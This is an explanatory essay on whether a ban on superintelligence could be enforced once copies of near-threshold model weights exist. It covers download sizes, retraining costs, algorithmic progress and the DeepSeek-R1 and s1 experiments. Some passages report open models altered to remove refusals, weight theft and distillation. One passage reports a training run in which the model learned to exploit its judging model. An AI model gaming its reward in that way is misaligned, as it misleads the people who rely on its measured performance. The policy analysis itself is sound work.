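# Copies of near-superintelligent models and whether a later ban could still be enforced

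## What a ban at the superintelligence threshold leaves uncontrolled

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal, and since 2025 a large public campaign has asked governments to prohibit it. Many of the proposed bans would apply only to AI at or above a threshold level of capability. One objection is that by the time a ban takes effect, developers may have published models just short of the threshold, or thieves may have stolen them, and anyone with a copy could try to develop it into superintelligence in private.

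Suppose a ban takes effect just as a laboratory nears superintelligence, and the laboratory stops its training run. Some months earlier, however, a competitor released a slightly weaker model for anyone to download. Complete copies are now on several thousand private machines in universities, company server rooms and homes, some of them in countries that never adopted the ban. Keeping a copy is legal because the model is below the threshold. If one of the owners finds a way to improve the model past the threshold, the regulator will not know which machine to inspect.

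The case is invented, but downloadable models do follow closely behind the best private ones today. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, put it at less than a year on prominent tests. These estimates don't establish whether the gap would stay that small close to superintelligence.

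### Weights, and how a model gets them

Nearly all of today's leading models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected nodes. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights then contain what the model has learned. A finished model consists of a very large file of weights and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them, and anyone who has both can run the model, copy it or train it further.

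Training happens in stages that differ a good deal in cost. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the network learns general knowledge and skills from billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

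After pre-training, developers refine the model in a stage called post-training, for instance by training it on worked examples from one field (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so no human has to judge which outputs to reward. Post-training generally takes less computing power than pre-training but more human labour. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

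Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, many recent models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and they solve harder problems when operators give them more computing power for those steps. Operators can also surround a model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer.

Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at inference, and less from making models bigger. This creates two problems for a ban with a capability threshold. Anyone who obtains a model's weights already has the result of pre-training, the most expensive stage, and does not have to pay for it again. And a test on the day of release measures what the model can do with its post-training and surrounding software at that time, but the same weights may do more a year later in someone else's hands.

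### Access through a server and possession of a copy

A developer can let the public use a model while keeping its weights on servers that the developer controls or rents. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Developers call such a model closed. Some let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The developer can log requests, block some of them, suspend accounts, and correct a fault for every user at once. It can also switch the model off, and a government with authority over the developer could order it to.

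An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared, because the training data and code tend to stay private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, explains that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the data and code, but they can still retrain it extensively and put it to new uses with the weights alone, which is what matters for control.

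Developers and governments have good reasons to favour open release. It lets researchers examine a model directly, lets hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own computers, and lets people who could never afford pre-training build on the model, for example by making a version for a minority language. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well be enough to justify releasing it.

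Releasing an open-weight model is permanent, with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. The big hosting sites, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier for casual misusers. A takedown does little to stop a determined person, who can find the file on another site or may have saved it already. A repaired version helps only if whoever has the old one chooses to install it.

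The developer's safeguards don't stay in place either. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face that users have deliberately altered to remove refusals. Those are only the versions people chose to post. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is difficult even to establish how far open models have spread and what people do with them. A regulator trying to recover the copies would start without a list of who has them.

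### How easily a copy moves

The largest open-weight models make a useful test of whether sheer size gets in the way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a system that the Chinese company released in July 2026, gives the number of weights as 2.8 trillion and the format as one that uses 4 bits (binary digits) for each. A byte is 8 bits, so the size of the file follows:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

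A fast office or home connection carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second:

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours and 7 minutes.

The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and adds about 20 minutes. On a slower line of 100 megabits per second, it would take about a day and a half. The download fits on a single pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive.

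Storing each weight in 4 bits compresses the model without making it a poor copy, because Moonshot adapted the model to this format during post-training. The compressed file is the version Moonshot intends people to use. The argument also holds without compression, since at 16 bits per weight the model would take 5.6 terabytes, which the same 1-gigabit line would carry in about twelve and a half hours.

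Running the model is much harder than storing it. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Few individuals own that much hardware, but they can rent time on it. Willison found seven providers offering the model on the day the weights came out. Retraining a model of this size normally takes more hardware than running it. Far more people can therefore keep a copy than improve it, and even a reliable count of downloads would greatly overstate the size of the second group. But a copy costs almost nothing to keep, and its owner can store it until chips get cheaper or methods improve.

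Licences impose few conditions on all this. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the weights free of charge. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, and very large commercial products must display the model's name. Neither requirement applies to purely internal use. Users must also obey applicable law, so in principle a later ban would bind everyone within its jurisdiction who holds a copy. However, the licence gives Moonshot no technical means of finding those people or deleting their copies. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

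People already routinely redistribute released models. For example, an individual user's page on Hugging Face holds a complete copy of Moonshot AI's release, all 118 files. If the company took down its own page, that copy would stay online until someone removed it too, and any copies on machines that no website lists would also remain.

Kimi K3 serves here as a measure of size, not as an example of a model on the verge of superintelligence. Moonshot AI conceded at launch that it trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones. A near-threshold model, one that somebody could bring across the threshold with far less effort than building a new one, might be several times larger than Kimi K3. Transferring its file would still take only hours or days.

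### Publication, theft and distillation

Publishing a model is the simplest way for its developer to lose control of it. The developer chooses to publish, usually announces the release in advance, and could in principle agree or be required not to publish.

Theft can also create uncontrolled copies, even if the developer never decides to release the model. The developer can't recall or monitor a stolen copy, just as it can't recall or monitor a published one. Bengio and colleagues point out that closed models are attractive targets because they are expensive to develop and, on average, more capable than open ones. A thief would have the stronger model without the legal and commercial reasons for caution that restrain a legitimate company. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. But this is limited reassurance, because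 a capable spy has good reason to keep a successful theft secret, and they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Distillation can reproduce part of a model's ability without access to its weights. An outsider asks a strong model a large number of questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers. Developers also do this with their own models to save money. Bengio and colleagues mention that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used reasoning outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune its V3 model for a reported 10,000 dollars or so. That figure excludes pre-training. The imitator needs a reasonably good model to start from, but can use an open-weight one. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not fully protect a model that outsiders can query, although distillation produces an approximation rather than a copy.

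### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised and released in October 2025. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A context paragraph above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

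Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and American political strategist Steve Bannon among the first supporters of the Statement. The supporter count on the Statement's page later passed 71,000.

The Statement would prohibit only the development of superintelligence. It does not address whether companies may keep publishing models below that threshold, how well they must guard them, or what happens to copies already in circulation. It would be unfair to read much into this omission, because the Statement is a single sentence that people as far apart as Hinton and Bannon could sign, and the organisers describe its purpose as showing how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A signatory could consistently want strict controls on earlier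 models as well. People who draft actual rules have to decide how to treat these models, and some set the threshold much lower. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop nearly all work that advances general AI capabilities.

The objection is that a law adopting the Statement's sentence unchanged would stop the few laboratories that regulators can see, but would not affect uncontrolled copies of earlier, near-threshold models. If those models needed little enough additional training, computing power or research to cross the threshold, many actors could do that work in places where no regulator can stop them. The ban would then work only if governments had already controlled the release and security of the earlier models.

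## What theory says about the step from a copied model to superintelligence

The objection to a ban at the superintelligence threshold rests on four premises:

1. Uncontrolled copies of near-threshold models will exist before the ban applies.
2. Taking such a copy across the threshold costs much less than building a superintelligence from nothing.
3. Many actors can afford this remaining step.
4. Regulators cannot detect or stop all of them.

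The conclusion is that a ban which begins at the threshold comes too late unless earlier models were already under control.

Whether copies will exist in time depends on how closely published models trail the best closed ones, how well companies guard the models they don't publish, and how the ban is worded. A ban with a low enough threshold would take effect before anyone had built a near-superintelligent model. Experiments in which researchers retrain released models give some idea of what the remaining step would cost. The number of actors who could afford it depends mostly on who owns or can rent enough chips, and studies of enforcement examine whether regulators could find those actors.

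The claim that the last step takes few resources is partly true by definition, since a model counts as near-threshold only if that is the case. It is still uncertain whether anyone will build such a model before the ban and lose control of it. Superintelligence might also need a new design that cannot reuse today's weights. In that case the copies would be of little help to their holders, and the objection would fail however many copies there were.

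The number of capable actors matters because one success could be enough. Suppose each actor independently has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold before regulators intervene. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 3% with three actors (1 − 0.99³) and about 63% with a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1% is made up for illustration, and actors who start from the same model and published methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the 63% figure. Still, a regulator who can cope with three laboratories may not be able to cope with a hundred small groups.

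### Three routes across the threshold

The most obvious route is to train the copy further. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025, puts post-training below 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the 2023 to 2025 models it covers, although some, such as xAI's Grok 4, used a lot more. If the step to superintelligence were like ordinary post-training, the holder of the copy could avoid most of the original training cost, but for a leading model the rest might still come to tens of millions of dollars.

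The holder also needs something to train on. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) describes how companies now build virtual environments, similar to video games, in which a model can practise a task a vast number of times for rewards. Artificial training data works fairly well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. But superintelligence has to cover all cognitive tasks, and no program can mark a diplomatic strategy or a theory of history that way. Transformer's article suggests that AI will probably need new methods to learn as much from a few examples as people do. A copy of the weights does not include those methods.

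A holder could also leave the weights unchanged and give the model more computing power at inference, so that it can reason for longer or many copies can work on a problem together. A law that counts the operations used in training would not cover this. But the holder would have to pay for the extra computing power on every problem, instead of paying once for training and keeping the improved weights. Working longer also probably can't make up for every ability a model lacks. The same file might fall short of superintelligence on 64 chips and qualify on 100,000, so anyone who drafts a capability threshold has to specify how much computing power the test allows.

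In the remaining route, the holder runs many copies as AI researchers. They look for better training methods, write the code and plan the experiments, and the holder applies what they find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what might happen once AI can fully automate AI research, meaning that a company could replace each researcher with 30 AI systems of the same ability, each working at 30 times human speed. The simulation assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software, which includes data and fine-tuning as well as algorithms. On that assumption, a holder who cannot get more chips can pursue only the software half. Forethought says that guesswork heavily influences the results.

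All three routes need chips, though in different amounts and for different lengths of time.

### How long a holder would have to wait

A holder who can't afford the remaining step today may be able to afford it later, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. Suppose the step needs G times as much computing power as the holder has, and that better methods divide the requirement by a every year. After t years the holder is short by a factor of G/aᵗ. The holder can take the step once this factor has fallen to 1, so the wait in years is

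t = ln G / ln a,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A small company with 160 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have spent around 5 million dollars on them, based on MIRI's 2025 price of about 500,000 dollars for 16. If the chips train at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in a year. If the remaining step took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fifty times Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, G would be 100. The table shows the wait in years for this value of G and two others.

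| Requirement falls each year by a factor of | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Nobody knows G for the step to superintelligence. But the wait depends on the logarithm of G, so a tenfold error in G changes the wait by only about two years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest.

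Cheaper chips would shorten the wait a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A holder who spends the same amount on newer chips would therefore gain a factor of 3.9 a year instead of 3, and would wait 3.4 years instead of 4.2 when G is 100.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

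The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. It covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study, and the 6 in the table is the top of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more estimates close to these. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues derived about 3 from the falling price of running models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability. They found higher rates than earlier work did, but described their results as broadly consistent with it.

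The MIRI researcher's figures are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability. For each score, the author fitted a line to the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how quickly the minimum fell. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall by a factor of about 60 a year, and the median gives 16. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. When G is 100, that interval corresponds to a wait of between 6.6 years and about ten months.

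The two calculations disagree partly because they cover different stages. The 2024 study measured pre-training, whereas the later one covers finished models, which also benefit from improvements in post-training.

They also measure different kinds of progress. The MIRI researcher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the cost of a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers know the goal is attainable, often have some idea how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Developers at the frontier have none of these advantages, because nobody has yet reached the next capability.

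The data are also very noisy. The lines for individual scores range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. One commenter objected that two unusually expensive models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result, but withdrew the objection after the author removed both and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16. The commenter agreed that 3 is too low but still thought the method overstates catch-up, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and partly because newer models do well by using more computing power at inference. According to the MIRI researcher, Ho and colleagues tried almost the same method in an appendix, got values from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and considered the method unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them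 by nearly a factor of ten.

None of these rates quite fits the remaining step. The figure of 3 comes mainly from the stage the holder has skipped. The figures of 16 and 60 describe followers, and as long as the ban holds there is no superintelligence to follow. The holder would be trying to build the first one, with fewer chips than the laboratories that had stopped short of it. A catch-up rate would fit better if an uncontrolled copy were well behind the best closed models, because the holder could imitate those models for part of the way.

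Small holders may also gain less than average from new algorithms. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. Innovations that work equally well at any scale together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of an innovation that depends on scale, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. A copied model already benefits from such innovations through its pre-training, but a holder with a modest cluster may gain much less from the next one.

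For these reasons, 3 to 6 seems a better starting point than 60 for a holder working alone beyond the frontier, though this is very uncertain. The formula also assumes that progress is smooth. If superintelligence requires an idea nobody has had yet, no value of G is large enough until somebody has it, after which the wait could be very short.

### How a halt to research would change the wait

The formula assumes that somebody keeps improving the methods and that the holder can learn about the improvements. If all such research stopped, a would be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and a holder with too few chips would wait forever. If research only partly stopped, and what remained cut the requirement by a factor of just 1.2 a year, the wait for G = 100 would be about 25 years.

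A ban on superintelligence alone would not have this effect. Universities and companies could go on publishing better ways to train models below the threshold, and holders could use those methods to get above it. MIRI makes the same point about limits on the size of training runs, so its proposed agreement would also restrict research into AI algorithms. That restriction might not cover better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

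ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) provides some evidence that followers depend on leaders. It estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Following includes training on American models' outputs, reusing methods that American laboratories have shown to work, and picking up ideas from blog posts and parties. If large companies with their own research staff benefit this much from the leaders, a small group with a downloaded model probably benefits more. A halt at the frontier would slow such groups down even without inspections.

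But a halt to research makes existing copies more valuable. Suppose that building a superintelligence from scratch would take 100 times as much computing power as the remaining step. By the same formula, an actor with too few chips even for the remaining step would get there 4.2 years sooner with a copy than without one if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, and 1.1 years sooner if it falls by a factor of 60. Copies matter less when methods improve very quickly, because people without one will soon have enough computing power to start from scratch. If methods stop improving, an actor with enough chips for the remaining step but too few for a full training run can reach superintelligence only with a copy.

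A research halt therefore does not stop actors whose G is 1 or less on the day it begins, since they can already take the step with existing methods. It can stop the others, who would have had to wait for better methods, but a laboratory's unpublished methods might still leak after the halt, and a holder could use the copies to continue the research in secret.

### Cheaper capabilities and the position of the leaders

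Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analysed how falling costs affect the gap between large and small developers. In their model, performance depends on the money invested in training compute, how many operations a dollar buys, and how well algorithms turn operations into performance. An improvement in either of the last two lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance each actor can get for the same investment (the performance effect).

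Greater efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency also raises the performance a given budget can achieve, which is called the performance effect. If a laboratory has $1 billion for training and a small firm has $10 million, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the firm train a model that would previously have cost $100 million, and lets the laboratory train one that would have cost $10 billion. The firm reaches new levels of performance, but the laboratory stays as far ahead as before.

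Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest investors will usually be the first to develop dangerous capabilities, and that these will spread to others later. That gives governments some time to prepare, and the leaders can use their stronger models to build defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before others exploit them with weaker models. Releasing the weights shortens this time, because other actors no longer have to make the investment.

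A ban at the threshold interferes with this pattern because it sets a legal ceiling on performance. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders' advantage shrinks wherever there is such a ceiling, since they gain little from further efficiency while smaller actors catch up. Companies that obey the ban stop just below the threshold, but the access effect continues to bring that level within reach of more people. It also brings levels above the threshold within reach of those who ignore the law.

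The ban would also remove a defence that many people count on. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) reports an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo thinks dangerous users of open models would achieve little, because superintelligent closed models would already be working for governments and would find them. The paper replies that this would take worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up quickly or by itself. Under a ban that works, the law-abiding side would have no superintelligences. It would still have more chips and the best permitted models, which might be enough against a small group just short of superintelligence but perhaps not against one that had reached it.

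### Whether holders can improve what they have copied

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that people who hold a copied model can take the remaining step to superintelligence. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he recalls that he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading laboratory. He writes that AI instead turned out to depend on computing power and large-scale training, and that people with open weights today "can use it but not improve upon it".

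Taken literally, this is wrong, since people who hold open models constantly fine-tune them and remove the models' refusals. Alexander presumably means that holders cannot make a model more capable than those of the leading companies, which is far more plausible.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, gives a fuller version of the argument on the forum LessWrong. The author, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, is very worried about AI that improves itself, but thinks that only the leading laboratories can bring it about soon. Current open models are not intelligent enough to do it and cannot work on their own for long enough. Other laboratories also lack the computing power that training and research require, and the leading companies' internal models are far ahead. danielms therefore wants governments to stop development at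 the frontier and sees no need for them to ban open models.

Both authors describe the models of 2026. A halt at the frontier today would stop open models at a level where, if danielms is right, holders could do little with them. A ban that waited for the threshold would leave holders with much stronger models. The point about intelligence might then no longer apply, though the point about computing power still would.

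One reply is that a near-threshold model might do the research itself, and there is already some evidence that models contribute to it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic with unusual access in autumn 2026. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), whose author works at OpenAI, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Sceptics object that the public report omits a lot of the data, and that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

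This is weaker evidence about a small holder than about Anthropic. Copied models can replace the expert staff that a small group lacks, but the group still needs chips to test the models' ideas, and running the models takes up some of the chips it has. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, each further gain takes exponentially more computing power and money. If he is right, a holder with a fixed cluster would make some progress and then slow down. Naam wrote before METR's study appeared, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

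Automated research could still matter without causing runaway growth. If the copies' work raised the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the wait for G = 100 would fall from 4.2 years to 2.1.

The other reply is that what people can get out of a set of weights grows after release. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before there was a public recipe for teaching such a model to reason at length. By February 2025 anyone with the weights and enough hardware could fine-tune them on s1, a public set of about a thousand worked examples of such reasoning. Other people had invented the method, and it worked on weights the holders already had. A developer who tested Llama on the day of release could not have measured this ability. In the same way, a developer could release a model well short of the threshold that later methods will bring close to it. On this view governments should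 judge a release by the computing power that went into it, because that is fixed, while the abilities people can get from the model are not.

This reply is also limited because it depends on somebody continuing to invent methods. It is strong if a ban leaves other AI research alone, but much weaker if that research stops too.

The replies counter Alexander's claim that holders cannot improve a model, but danielms's point about computing power still stands. The holders able to improve a near-threshold model further would probably be governments, technology companies and a few well-funded groups with hundreds or thousands of chips. They outnumber the leading laboratories, and the access effect would increase their number every year.

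### Models that are dangerous to run

MIRI argues for stopping earlier, before anyone creates a system that could automate AI research. Such a system would probably come before superintelligence, and MIRI expects it could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Its proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would first check whether a group of chips is running an existing model or training a new one.

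Inspectors can rely on the distinction between running and training a model only while existing models are safe to run. Once a model can do AI research, running it is a way of developing AI. An inspector could correctly report that a cluster was running only inference while the copies on it worked out how to reach superintelligence. Governments would then have to control inference as well as training on every cluster large enough to run the model. This is a bigger task because more places have the hardware to run a model than to retrain it. It is also more intrusive because ordinary customers use inference too, so inspectors would have to find out what a model was working on to distinguish AI research from uses such as payroll.

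Stopping earlier avoids this, provided that nobody has already published or lost a model that can do the research. But the world then gives up whatever useful models it could have built between the stopping point and the threshold.

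## What experiments show about modifying a released model

Nobody can yet measure the remaining step to superintelligence, because nobody has a model that is close enough. But researchers have often trained existing models further and recorded the cost and the gain, which gives some idea of what the holder of a copy could do. Other researchers have tried to build models that resist such training, and then attacked them to find out how long the resistance lasts.

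In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed early evidence that people can improve a finished model cheaply, using techniques such as teaching it to use a web browser, writing better prompts, and picking the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improved model does as well on a task as an unimproved one trained with five times as much computing power. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

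These numbers come from a review of published results, not from new experiments, and a technique that helps with one task may do little for another. But Davidson and colleagues already recognized that regulation is difficult because a wide range of actors could enhance a frontier model once they had access to it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the cost of adding reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in unusual detail. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had gone through pre-training but not post-training. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a program to check the final answers. At this stage DeepSeek did not show the model any examples of good reasoning.

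For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward r. The algorithm then calculated the advantage of each answer over the others:

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets 4 of the 16 right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that succeeds at least occasionally.

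DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with a longer procedure that combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that public discussion often confuses R1's pre-training with its reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the base model. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the training that turned it into R1 only later, with the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Both sets of figures assume a price of 2 dollars per hour for each H800, a chip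 Nvidia developed for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.3% of the 2,783,000 used to train the base model. A company with 160 H100s could supply those 147,000 chip-hours in about 38 days, if the training fit in the chips' memory.

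These figures leave out earlier research. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. If those estimates include staff, equipment and failed attempts, they can't fairly be compared with R1's $294,000, which covers only the work in the table. DeepSeek also tried two other methods for R1 that did not work well enough. Someone who copies the published recipe can avoid these failures, but a holder who tries to go beyond every published recipe will have to pay for their own.

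The next table compares R1 with V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had made from the same base. All scores except the Codeforces rating are percentages.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 |
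| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The comparison probably understates how much the added stage improved reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that V3's chat version had already learned from an R1-series model. This may be why the chat version scored 39.2% on AIME, while the base model scored 15.6% without further training.

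The largest gains came in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check answers quickly. The gain in repairing real software was much smaller. DeepSeek says this is because repairs take a long time to test, so it had not used much reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 did well on two tests of open-ended writing and conversation, but another AI model judges the answers in those tests.

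In one run where DeepSeek used a model instead of a program to assign rewards, the rewards kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the judging model. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task with a reliable checker, but describes tasks without one as an open problem.

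### Copying the reasoning into other companies' models

DeepSeek also tried distillation, which takes less compute, on models it had not built. It fine-tuned six of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with R1 as the main teacher.

DeepSeek found that training the 32-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate the 800,000 examples worked better than reinforcement learning. A copy trained only on the examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a copy put through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The copy trained on the examples also did better on every other test in the comparison.

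The gains were uneven. Even the smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion weights, beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on AIME, by 28.9% to 9.3%. But on advanced science questions it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%. A holder can make a small model perform well in one subject without making it strong in general.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how few examples would be enough. They collected about 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write reasoning and answers for them, and selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well presented. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost roughly 14 dollars at the rate DeepSeek used.

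On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. Muennighoff and colleagues then used software at inference that could stop the model from ending its reasoning and add the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistake. With this change it got 17 right. Its score on advanced science questions rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. The gains levelled off after about six interruptions, and the model could get caught in loops.

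The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000, while less careful selections of 1,000 did much worse. An AI model graded about half of the chosen solutions as wrong. The student model seems to have learned a way of working from them more than any particular facts.

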